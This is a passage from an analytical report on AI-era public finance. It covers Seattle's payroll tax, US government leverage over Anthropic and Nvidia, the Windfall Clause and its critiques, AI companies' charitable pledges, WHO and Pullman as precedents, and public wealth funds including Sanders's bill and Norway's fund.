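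The same dependence gives the payers some leverage. In 2021, 48 employers paid 83% of the tax, according to the Washington Research Council. The ten largest accounted for nearly all of the fall in revenue the following year. GeekWire reports that ten companies, nine of them technology-related, now pay three quarters of the tax, and that the city would lose about $50 million a year if a big company moved 10,000 workers away. Seattle created the tax for housing and other special programmes, but it has moved about $201 million of the revenue into its general budget, according to GeekWire's article on the business group's complaints. That is about a tenth of the general fund in the City of Seattle's *2026 Adopted Budget*.

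Some employers may be leaving gradually. Neighbouring Bellevue has no comparable tax, and the business group estimates that JumpStart costs affected employers between $1,450 and $9,390 per job in 2026. The Downtown Seattle Association's *JumpStart Promised Growth. Seattle Got an Economic Slowdown* (2026) reports that 32% of office space in Seattle's central business district was empty in 2025, compared with 6.7% in 2019. The association opposes the tax in its present form, and its comparison starts before the pandemic, when few people worked from home. Remote work probably explains much of the rise, although Axios (2026) reports that office demand has recovered less in Seattle than in any other major US city it compared.

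Not every loss of revenue is a response to the tax. Dailyfly's *Amazon layoffs threaten Seattle's payroll tax and holiday sales revenue* estimates that one round of job cuts at Amazon would cost the city between $6 million and $12.1 million in payroll tax. Only 1,887 of the 14,000 cuts were in Seattle, so the city's tax is very unlikely to have been the main reason for them.

The Downtown Seattle Association wants the city to offer incentives and temporarily suspend payroll or business taxes for companies that invest there. It does not ask for outright repeal. The proposal resembles the special tax cut in the worked example and carries the same risk that every large employer will want one.

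### The case that governments hold the stronger hand

Seattle could tax Amazon, but it had few other ways to put pressure on the company. A national government can refuse a company a licence, cancel its contracts, seize its property and arrest its managers. Carvalho notes that governments nationalized factories or took control of them during major wars. Oil-producing countries did much the same to foreign companies in the 1970s. If a firm tried to cut off a powerful state's funding, the state might take over the firm.

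The US Department of Defense used its power as a customer against Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and allowed the military to use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. The designation threatened more than the contract, because companies that worked for the military might have to stop using Claude in that work.

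Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

The government could hurt Anthropic but could not quickly make the company give in, and the government had to defend itself in court. Neither side depended much on the other for money. Anthropic had many other customers, and the government was not relying on Anthropic's taxes to pay for pensions. In the worked example, a state that ruined its largest taxpayer would lose 15 from its budget, so it would have to be more careful.

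The US government used an export licence to obtain money from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. In August 2025 the company agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from selling its H20 chip in China in return for permission to export it. AMD, a smaller rival, accepted similar terms. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a rule to implement the arrangement. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the administration then imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States before going on to other countries.

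Although Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world, it agreed to pay for access to a market that the US government could close. In Seattle in 2018, by contrast, Amazon had something to withhold and the city gave way. But a government that sells permission has a reason to keep granting it. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of chips in China under the original terms, the US government would receive $1.5 billion, and it would lose that money if it later refused a licence on security grounds. Owning shares in the company would create a similar conflict.

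Few other governments could do what the United States did in these cases. Nvidia needed American permission to sell to its Chinese customers, and Anthropic risked losing business throughout the world's largest defence industry. Ireland cannot block Apple's sales in China, and it has no comparable military budget to withhold from Microsoft. It can still change its tax laws or enforce European rules against these companies, but it would do so knowing that much of its revenue comes from a few such companies.

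## When companies give money or provide services themselves

A company that gives money away owes only what it has promised. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed plan for a windfall clause, a contractual promise to share extremely large profits. An AI developer would sign the contract now, while such profits are unlikely.

### What a windfall clause would require

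The plan measures a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output, so the threshold rises as the economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of about 1% of world output as a windfall, but the company would start making small payments at 0.1%. These early payments would let everyone practise while little was at stake, and would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant the promise to be binding.

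The example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The rates are illustrative and work like income tax brackets.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
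| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488 billion, or about 10% of its profit. Because each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, the company always keeps more if it earns more. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they thought only Saudi Aramco was profitable enough to owe anything. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output.

These rates raise far more from one giant company than from several large ones with the same total profit. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four AI companies with profit margins of 30% would each make $3 trillion in profit, less than 0.5% of world output. Each would owe only about $23 billion, for a total of $93 billion. A single company that made the same $12 trillion would owe about $1.1 trillion, twelve times as much. Four companies could therefore dominate an economy and give away less than 1% of their profits. Lower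 thresholds would fix this, but they would also make companies less willing to sign.

### Why directors could agree to it

Directors of an American company have a duty to act in its interests, but this does not necessarily rule out giving away $488 billion. Most of the large American companies relevant here are registered in Delaware, where judges rarely overrule business decisions but do expect donations to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

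O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected cost today is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The whole company had been worth only $100 million earlier that year, so the options were probably reasonable at the time.

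This defence weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 10%, the same promise would cost $6.5 billion, and directors would find it harder to justify. O’Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign early.

O'Keefe and colleagues also list what a signatory would gain, including public goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that governments will tax it heavily or seize its assets. That last benefit could come at the public's expense. If a parliament drops a tax worth 20% of profits because a company has promised 10%, the public loses half the money and its say over the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want this. They support taxing windfalls and suggest that an independent body could release a company from the clause if a suitable tax replaced it.

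Their best argument for a gift over a tax is that a gift could reach countries without an AI developer. A national tax mainly benefits people in the country that collects it, while the clause could send money to Kenya. Kenya's parliament still could not count on receiving it.

### Who would spend the money

O’Keefe and colleagues outline three bodies that could receive the payments:

- A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would have experts choose the projects that do the most good per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country.
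- A *Windfall Trust* would hold money for everyone alive in equal shares. If ten billion people shared the $488 billion, each would receive about $49 a year.
- An *AI for Good Fund* would pay specialist teams to use AI on problems such as disease and poverty. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share control of its board.

Forty-nine dollars would matter a great deal to a family in extreme poverty but would pay for very little of a Portuguese pensioner's medical care. A global fund of this size could supplement national budgets but not replace them.

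These plans would let companies keep some influence, partly to persuade them to sign. The first fund could require recipients to publicize the company's role, and AI companies could have seats on the third fund's board.

### Three objections to the clause

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly empower managers. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company so profitable that the clause takes half its profits. The clause would reduce her own share to 5% of the profits but let her decide which causes receive another 50%. She could not spend that 50% on herself, but she could support causes that mattered to her politically. Rivals who disliked her politics would have a stronger reason to develop advanced AI before she did, which could make them less careful about safety.

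A reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues would give the money to bodies outside the company's control. The essay's author answered that managers would probably have a large say in setting up those bodies, and suggested naming the recipients in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. This would remove most of the managers' discretion, but also one of the incentives to sign.

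The clause could also drive investors away. If two developers have equal prospects and only one has promised to give away part of its profits, investors will pay more for shares in the other. O'Keefe and colleagues take this seriously because the more responsible companies might sign and then lose to competitors that hadn't. They propose that a company could keep its promise by giving away shares, and sell new investors special shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

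It is hard to exempt new investors without giving the company a way out of its obligation. If a company had 80 shares that carried the obligation and issued 10 that did not, the top rate would fall from 50% to 44%. A young company could sell most of its equity as exempt shares, buy back the original shares and end up owing almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

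Enforcement is probably the most serious difficulty. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, examines what would happen in an English court if a company broke its promise before the windfall arrived. The recipients would have lost only a chance of future money, and a judge might consider that chance too speculative to compensate. The low odds of a windfall, which keep the promise's expected cost low enough for directors to sign, would also reduce the damages for breaking it. Promising shares instead of cash might help, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay a sum of money. The parties could also agree on a panel of experts to estimate the loss, although the company would push for experts who doubted that AI would be so profitable.

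A company might also sell its technology to a buyer that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause would apply to the proceeds, so the company would gain nothing by selling the technology for less than it was worth. But a company that sold early, before anyone was sure of the value, could escape most of its obligation. In their 2060 example, a company that made a $1 trillion profit from the sale would owe only about $7 billion under the clause.

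The AI researcher Jan Leike raised a related problem in a 2020 critique, published in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Lawyers on a modest budget would have to write a contract that could withstand a company with trillions of dollars to spend on finding loopholes. Leike imagined the company outspending the contract's drafters by a million to one and doubted that courts had ever dealt with such a mismatch. A reader objected that extra spending on lawyers eventually achieves very little. The original proposal includes some protection, since it could require the company to pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court.

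A company may be able to renegotiate its promise instead of fighting it in court. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI as a precedent because it had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 OpenAI restructured and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a large shareholding, which may turn out to be worth more than the excess profits would have been. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, but the public, which the promise was meant to benefit, had no vote on the change.

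### What Anthropic and OpenAI had promised by December 2026

Anthropic's later commitments are much larger than its $350 million for policy research and fellowships. In October 2026 the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At Anthropic's valuation after its first day on the stock market, that stake would be worth about $87 billion. Spending 4% of that each year would come to $3.5 billion annually, roughly a quarter of what three corporate groups paid Ireland in tax in 2024.

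The fund resembles a windfall clause in that the board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic had not yet published the baseline, the rules for running the fund or a timetable for payments, and that shareholders still had to approve the plan. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a registered charity. Anthropic says this would give it more flexibility, for instance to make "direct distributions to specific populations" (from its announcement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). It also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

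Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their pledge, the fund and a programme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate about 20% of the company's shares to public purposes. At the same valuation, those shares would be worth about $350 billion, a thousand times as much as the research and fellowship money.

The founders can give away this wealth and still control most shareholder votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on key corporate matters and is held by a company the founders run. That share has no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so its voting power does not depend on how many ordinary shares the founders own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote 4.6 million shares that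 belong to charitable accounts called donor-advised funds, under irrevocable proxies, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares are about 2% of the holding listed under Amodei's name.

A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The trust might restrain the founders or protect the fund from investors who wanted the money back. But neither the people who would receive the fund's money nor any government has a say in choosing the trustees.

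Anthropic has offered to help pay for policies including wage insurance and, if unemployment reached 10%, more generous unemployment benefits. People now claim unemployment benefits as a legal right. If a company paid for part of them and then stopped, the government would have to decide whether to make up the difference.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellowship programme, Claude Corps, will give at least 400 host organizations a $10,000 grant and free use of the company's own Claude models. Although the gift is small, an organization that reorganized its work around Claude might find it expensive to switch when the free credits ran out.

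The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about one dollar granted for every 4,000 held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation got this shareholding in a restructuring that took place only in October 2025. At that time it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and helping society cope with the risks of AI. Its $250 million for workers and communities followed in May 2026.

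The foundation's wealth has probably grown since then, because investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, up from $852 billion in March (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)). But the foundation could not sell all its OpenAI shares quickly without lowering their price. It also controls OpenAI, so if it made a safety decision that reduced the company's profits, it would have less to spend on curing diseases.

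### Why a gift is harder to question than a tax

Parents can vote against a government that closes a children's clinic, but if a foundation stops paying for the clinic, they can do little more than ask it to reconsider. The political philosopher Rob Reich examines this difference in *Just Giving* (2018). A large foundation has no customers or voters to please, unlike a company or a politician. The organizations that know its work best often want its next grant, so they have a reason not to criticize it.

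The public also pays for part of many gifts without choosing their purpose. If a US company can deduct a $100 million donation in full, its federal tax bill falls by $21 million, but the company decides where all $100 million goes.

Reich still sees a role for foundations. They can support causes that matter to a minority but that a majority would never fund. They can also take risks that governments and companies find difficult. A minister who spends $50 million on a failed experiment may lose the next election, and a company needs a return within a few years. A foundation can wait twenty years for a result, and voters can then decide whether the government should adopt what worked.

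This defence applies well to Anthropic's $200 million for policy trials. If a city wants to know whether wage insurance helps people who lose their jobs to AI, a donor could pay for a trial within months, while a legislature might argue about it for years. The city would still have the results if the donor left when the trial ended. The defence does not cover a donor that pays for ten million pensions, because pensioners need the same payment every month rather than an experiment.

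Reich's argument also depends on the donor publishing failures as well as successes. An AI company that funds research on unemployment has an interest in the findings, since they could influence how heavily governments tax or regulate the company.

### The World Health Organization and its donors

The World Health Organization has relied on gifts for decades. Its member states pay fixed dues, but by 2020–21 these supplied only about 16% of its income. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, usually for purposes the donors specified. The Gates Foundation gave about $830 million in 2022–23, more than any government except those of the United States and Germany.

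Earmarked money can make an organization's spending differ from what its members would choose. In a 2008 article in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler and colleagues compared WHO's 2006–07 budget with the causes of illness and death. Infectious diseases received 87% of the money. Noncommunicable conditions such as heart disease and cancer received 12%, although they caused more than half of all deaths. Voluntary contributions favoured infectious diseases more strongly than members' dues did.

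This does not prove that the donors chose badly. A vaccine may save more lives per dollar than a cancer programme, so spending need not match the number of deaths. Many of the donors were also governments. But member states could not spend money on diabetes if a donor had given it for polio.

The Gates Foundation has spent heavily on polio, and its spending has had unplanned benefits. It helped pay for an emergency centre in Nigeria that coordinated polio vaccination. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in 2014, health officials used staff and methods from the polio programme to trace people who might have caught it, and stopped the outbreak within three months.

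The same arrangement made other health services depend on polio grants. In many African countries, the grants paid for WHO staff who also worked on measles or watched for new outbreaks. Success against polio would end the grants and put those jobs at risk. In 2018 WHO's members adopted a plan to keep the most important of these services going after the polio money ran out.

A government caused the worst recent loss of funding. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose almost a quarter of its staff. Public money can therefore disappear as suddenly as private money. But Americans who opposed the withdrawal could vote against the politicians responsible, whereas nobody can vote out the trustees of the Gates Foundation. Patients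 abroad who lost a service could not vote against either group.

The foundation has no vote in WHO's assembly, although it has been able to attend and speak at meetings since 2017. Its influence comes mainly from what it agrees to fund. To reduce WHO's reliance on earmarked gifts, member states agreed in 2022 to raise their dues, with the aim of covering half of its core budget by 2030–31.

### Pullman's company town

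Donors to WHO usually pay someone else to run clinics, but George Pullman, who manufactured railway sleeping cars, supplied services himself. In the 1880s his company built a town for its workers just south of Chicago and owned nearly everything in it, including the houses, shops, church, library and theatre. Pullman treated the town as an investment and expected it to earn 6% a year.

Many workers in the company town of Pullman, Illinois, lived better than they would have elsewhere, in brick houses with running water and good drains. The economist Richard Ely, who described the town in *Harper's* in 1885, admired its order and cleanliness but called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". The company could end a tenancy at ten days' notice, and residents were afraid to criticize the company openly.

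The danger of having one company in every role became clear after a financial crisis in 1893. Orders for railway cars fell, and the company cut wages by about a quarter but left rents unchanged. A worker who had earned $60 a month and paid $15 in rent would have seen the amount left after rent fall from $45 to $30, a drop of one third. A federal commission later found that the company's rents were 20% to 25% higher than those for similar housing in Chicago. The company replied that its business as a landlord had nothing to do with its business as an employer.

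In May 1894 workers asked the Pullman company to restore their wages or lower their rents. It refused, and soon afterwards dismissed three members of their committee. The workers went on strike, and railway employees across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent in troops, and the strike collapsed. In the year to July 1894, the company's wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million, while it paid shareholders $2.9 million, more than the year before.

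Pullman's workers lost their strike, but they had been able to stop his factory and disrupt the railways. People who relied on an automation firm without working for it could not do that, though they also would not risk losing their job and their home to the same company at the same time.

The tenants had been able to vote in Chicago's elections since 1889, when the city absorbed the area, but the city did not own their houses or set their rents. The attorney general of Illinois took the company to court, but the state's supreme court did not rule until 1898, when George Pullman was dead and the strike had been over for four years. It held that the company's charter did not allow it to own a town, and ordered it to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

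## When the public owns shares in the companies

If Pullman's tenants had owned half the shares in his company, they would have received half the dividends it paid in the year of the strike, and they could have voted against directors who refused to lower the rents. Some politicians and AI companies now propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would hold shares in automation firms for all citizens. It would usually do this through a *public wealth fund*, which uses the returns on its assets to fund services or pay dividends to citizens.

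### How a public wealth fund works

Who bears the cost of a fund's shares depends on how the fund acquires them. If a government borrows $100 billion and buys shares at the market price, the public gains only what the shares earn beyond the interest on the debt. If companies give the government the same shares, or have to pay them as a tax, the public gains the full $100 billion and the existing shareholders lose it.

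The fund also needs a spending rule. Suppose its investments earn 4% a year after inflation. If it pays out 5% of its value each year, it will be about 30% smaller after thirty years. If it pays out 3%, it will be about 30% larger.

Payments based on the fund's value move with the stock market. A fund that lost a third of its value, as the US government's Intel stake did in autumn 2026, would have to cut a $1,000 payment to $667. The fund could make the cut more gradual by basing payments on its average value over five years. If the value had been steady before the loss, the first cut would be $67.

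A government that owns shares also has to decide what to do with its votes. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't normally decide which products a company sells. The government can leave its votes unused, let a professional manager cast them, or have a political body use them to change what the company does.

Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that laws usually specify how a fund receives money and when it can spend it. The United States has no such rules for the company shares it has acquired since 2025. Income from those shares returns to the government without a set purpose, so nothing guarantees that profits from AI would help people who lost their jobs to it.

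### American proposals and holdings

The main American plans differ greatly in how much the public would own and in who would vote its shares. They can be compared with Norway's fund, the best-known public wealth fund.

| Arrangement | Stake | Who votes | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of OpenAI | No terms announced | Possibly a dividend for households |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | A commission of seven | 5% of the fund's value each year, for payments to citizens and for services |
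| US stake in Intel | About 10% | The government, without board seats | No set use |
| Norway's fund | At most 10% of a listed company's votes | The fund's managers at the central bank | About 3% of the fund's value each year, for the national budget |

In April, OpenAI proposed a fund that would invest in AI companies and in the many other businesses that use AI. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, notes that the company left policymakers and AI firms to work out together where the first money would come from. OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory.

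By June, senior officials were discussing whether AI companies might hand over shares voluntarily. Sam Altman had reportedly raised the idea with President Trump in 2025. Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks. In July, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the company might hand over 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $63 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that value each year, every American would get about $9 a year.

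When asked in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, President Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by early December.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a much larger fund. His office estimates, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that half the stock of the largest American AI companies would be worth about $7 trillion. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares within 90 days. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Smaller companies would pay when they reached that size.

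Besides automation firms, this definition would probably include some chipmakers and cloud companies, which may earn much of the rent from AI. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, also within 90 days, which is very little time for a company the size of Google.

Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the loss if their value fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the fund lost half its value, it would have to halve its payments to citizens.

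The bill has not become law, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

The Trump administration has acquired shares in companies without setting up a fund to hold them. CBS News, citing a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses and that Congress did not approve the strategy. Schena writes that the president suggested a national wealth fund in February 2025 but has made little progress on it. A policy researcher complained to Mint that the portfolio has no chief investment officer.

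The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already set aside for the chip industry. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of the $8.9 billion it paid came from grants the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The rest came from a programme called Secure Enclave. At U.S. Steel, the government instead obtained a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

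The government could take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia next. On 23 November 2026 Trump told an interviewer that he would have loved to take one but did not want a lawsuit. CBS News then cited a report that he was considering it anyway. The administration had not announced a plan.

### How a payout could discourage regulation

A $7 trillion public fund that paid out 5% a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Suppose Congress considers a safety rule that would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. If the fund held only AI shares, it would lose $700 billion, and each person's yearly payment would fall by $100. If it held shares across the whole economy, with only 5% of its money in AI companies, the rule would reduce its value by 0.5% and each yearly payment by $5.

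Now suppose the rule would prevent accidents and fraud that cost the average person $60 a year. With the diversified fund, the average person would be $55 a year better off. With the AI fund, they would be $40 a year worse off, and a family of four would receive $400 less from the fund each year. A politician who voted for the rule could expect criticism for that loss of income at the next election.

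It can be good for voters to share a company's losses. Without the fund, voters might support rules that cost the companies far more than the rules benefited anyone, because shareholders would bear nearly all the cost. If a rule lowered the companies' value because AI would do less useful work, society as a whole would be poorer, and voters who shared the loss would have a reason to compare it with the rule's benefit.

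The conflict is harder to defend when a rule mainly moves money from companies to their customers. Suppose a competition ruling forces AI companies to lower their prices, which moves $100 billion a year from them to their American customers. If the public owned half the shares, it would lose $50 billion as an owner and gain $100 billion as a customer, so it should welcome the ruling. But the gain would be spread across slightly lower prices on thousands of products, while people would see the whole loss in a single annual payment. If the customers were abroad, Americans would bear the loss without the gain.

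A government that taxes profits has the same conflict on a smaller scale. At the federal rate of 21%, it loses 21 cents in tax when a company's profit falls by a dollar. If the public also owned half the company, the public would lose about 60 cents, which is the 21 cents in tax plus half of the remaining 79. Share prices also react faster than tax receipts. Investors might sell as soon as a committee approved a safety bill, so the fund could lose value long before the new rules prevented any accidents.

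A smaller stake would reduce the conflict but also the income. If the same companies handed over 5% of their shares instead of 50%, the fund would pay each American about $100 a year, and the safety rule would cost each of them $10. The large fund could also become safer by gradually selling AI shares and buying others. OpenAI's proposal has this advantage, since its fund would invest widely from the start. But a fund that sold its AI shares would give up its votes in AI companies.

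### Would the public's votes prevent harm?

Sanders wants the public to keep those votes. He told reporters that the votes would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to Roll Call. If the companies obeyed an owner who cared about safety, the government might need fewer rules, and the conflict over regulation would matter less.

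A large shareholder can sometimes act where a regulator cannot. If a company planned to close its safety team and no law forbade it, Congress might take years to pass such a law. As a shareholder, the commission could object immediately and vote against the directors at the next board election. Directors who knew this might respond to the objection before it came to a vote.

The commissioners would have to decide which objections to make. The bill would direct them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Delaying a profitable but risky model would serve public safety but reduce the next payment to citizens, so the commission would face the same conflict as Congress.

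The fund could own half of a company's shares without getting half the votes. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the vote on key matters through a single special share, so half of the company's other shares would give the fund only about 25% of that vote. The company's trust would also still elect most of the board. The bill would require companies to hand over equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding, which may be meant to prevent this problem, but it is unclear how a company would hand over half of a single share.

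The fund's payments could also reduce its voting power. The companies would have to pay shareholders $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion on its half of the shares. If they spent the money on data centres instead and paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to make its payments. Its stake would shrink from 50% to about 24% in fourteen years, whatever happened to the share price. The fund could keep more of its votes by selling fewer shares, but the public would then receive less income.

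If the votes did give the commission real power, the president and Congress would decide who held it. The president would nominate all seven members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Some seats would go to people who represented labour or had expertise in AI safety, for example. No party could have more than four seats, but four is a majority. A president whose party controlled the Senate might therefore have four allies casting the largest block of votes in every major American AI company, including some that would supply the army and the police.

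A president can put pressure on companies without owning shares in them. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before announcing the government's stake in the company. According to CBS News, the White House was also instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to the top job at Nvidia. Shares would add a legal right to vote, which the next president would inherit. Companies can challenge threats in court, as Anthropic did against the Department of Defense, but suing a shareholder for voting is much harder.

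A company may also welcome the government as an owner. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* suggests that a stake would give OpenAI political protection from regulation, and give the government a reason to rescue the company if it got into trouble. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

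Altman has opposed bailouts, and Sanders's bill would bar the fund from paying for one. But Congress could pay for a bailout with other money, and it would be under great pressure to do so if every voter's annual payment depended on a company that was about to fail.

### Norway's fund and its ethics rules

Norway avoids many of these conflicts by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Its fund holds savings from oil and gas and is worth about $2.3 trillion. It invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. Under its spending rule, the government limits what it takes from the fund over time to the expected return after inflation, which it has estimated at 3% a year since 2017. At the fund's present value, 3% would be $69 billion a year, or about $12,000 for each Norwegian. The money goes into the national budget instead of to individuals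 and covers a quarter of public spending, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

These limits leave Norway's parliament fairly free to regulate AI. If it imposed a strict rule on AI services in Norway, Microsoft would lose only a small part of its worldwide sales, and the fund owns only a small part of Microsoft. An American rule could affect most of the company's business.

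Since 2004 the fund has also had an independent Council on Ethics, which investigates companies that may have violated human rights, damaged the environment or breached other standards approved by parliament. Until 2025 the council recommended which shares to sell, and the central bank's board, which made the final decision, usually agreed. The exclusion list had reached 206 companies by March 2026, according to El País' *Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros* (2026).

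The arrangement helped politicians resist pressure from large companies. Ola Mestad, a former chair of the council, told El País that Walmart had ignored the council's questions about abuses by suppliers. Walmart's managers then read on the front page of *The Wall Street Journal* that the fund was selling its shares in the company, and they asked to meet Norway's finance minister. The minister politely replied that choosing companies for the list was the council's job.

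In August 2025 the fund's decision to sell its shares in Caterpillar became public. Israel had used the American company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US government protested, and some senators wanted the fund's employees in New York to lose their visas. Norwegian politicians worried that the same reasoning would apply to technology companies with links to Israel's war. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said they had feared a forced sale of technology shares worth up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

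In November 2025 parliament voted by 85 to 17 to suspend ethical exclusions until new rules were in place, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The vote allowed the fund to keep its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies. The council still investigates companies but now sends its assessments to the fund's managers. Under interim rules described in the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, it no longer publishes its reasons for concern about a company. Outsiders have therefore lost a way to find out what the companies did and whether the managers acted on the council's advice.

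The government denies that it acted for fear of upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half its assets. Stoltenberg points to the fund's reliance on a few companies. Ten companies, mostly American technology firms, make up more than 20% of the value of its shares, so a decision about one company matters far more than it used to.

If Norway's fund had sold $230 billion in shares, it could have invested the proceeds elsewhere and would have lost only the extra growth, if any, of the companies it sold. To avoid this uncertain cost, Parliament suspended a system that had worked for two decades. If a democracy with small stakes and strict rules can set aside its principles for financial reasons, a country that owns half the shares in its AI companies may do so more often.

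The comparison is limited because Norway changed rules about what its fund could own, not laws about what technology companies could do. Its parliament also made the change openly, after the government explained the financial risk. Norway has never tried to run a large AI company through its shares, so its experience offers little evidence on whether Sanders's commission would use its votes well.

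In October 2026, a state-appointed review of the ethics rules proposed letting the fund invest in some nuclear weapons makers in allied countries, and warned that other governments might see sales made on ethical grounds as political acts and retaliate, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. The government is expected to propose new rules in the spring of 2027, with parliament voting in the middle of the year. The suspension remains in force until then.

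Norway's approach may be more useful to countries without automation firms than to the United States. Kenya or Portugal could buy shares in American AI companies and receive some of the profits they cannot tax. But at a payout of 3%, a country would need about $3,300 in shares per person to pay each citizen $100 a year, which is more than Kenya's economy produces per person in a year. Norway could afford its fund because it sold oil, and even Norway had to consider how the United States might react to its investment decisions.

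### Public opinion and critics

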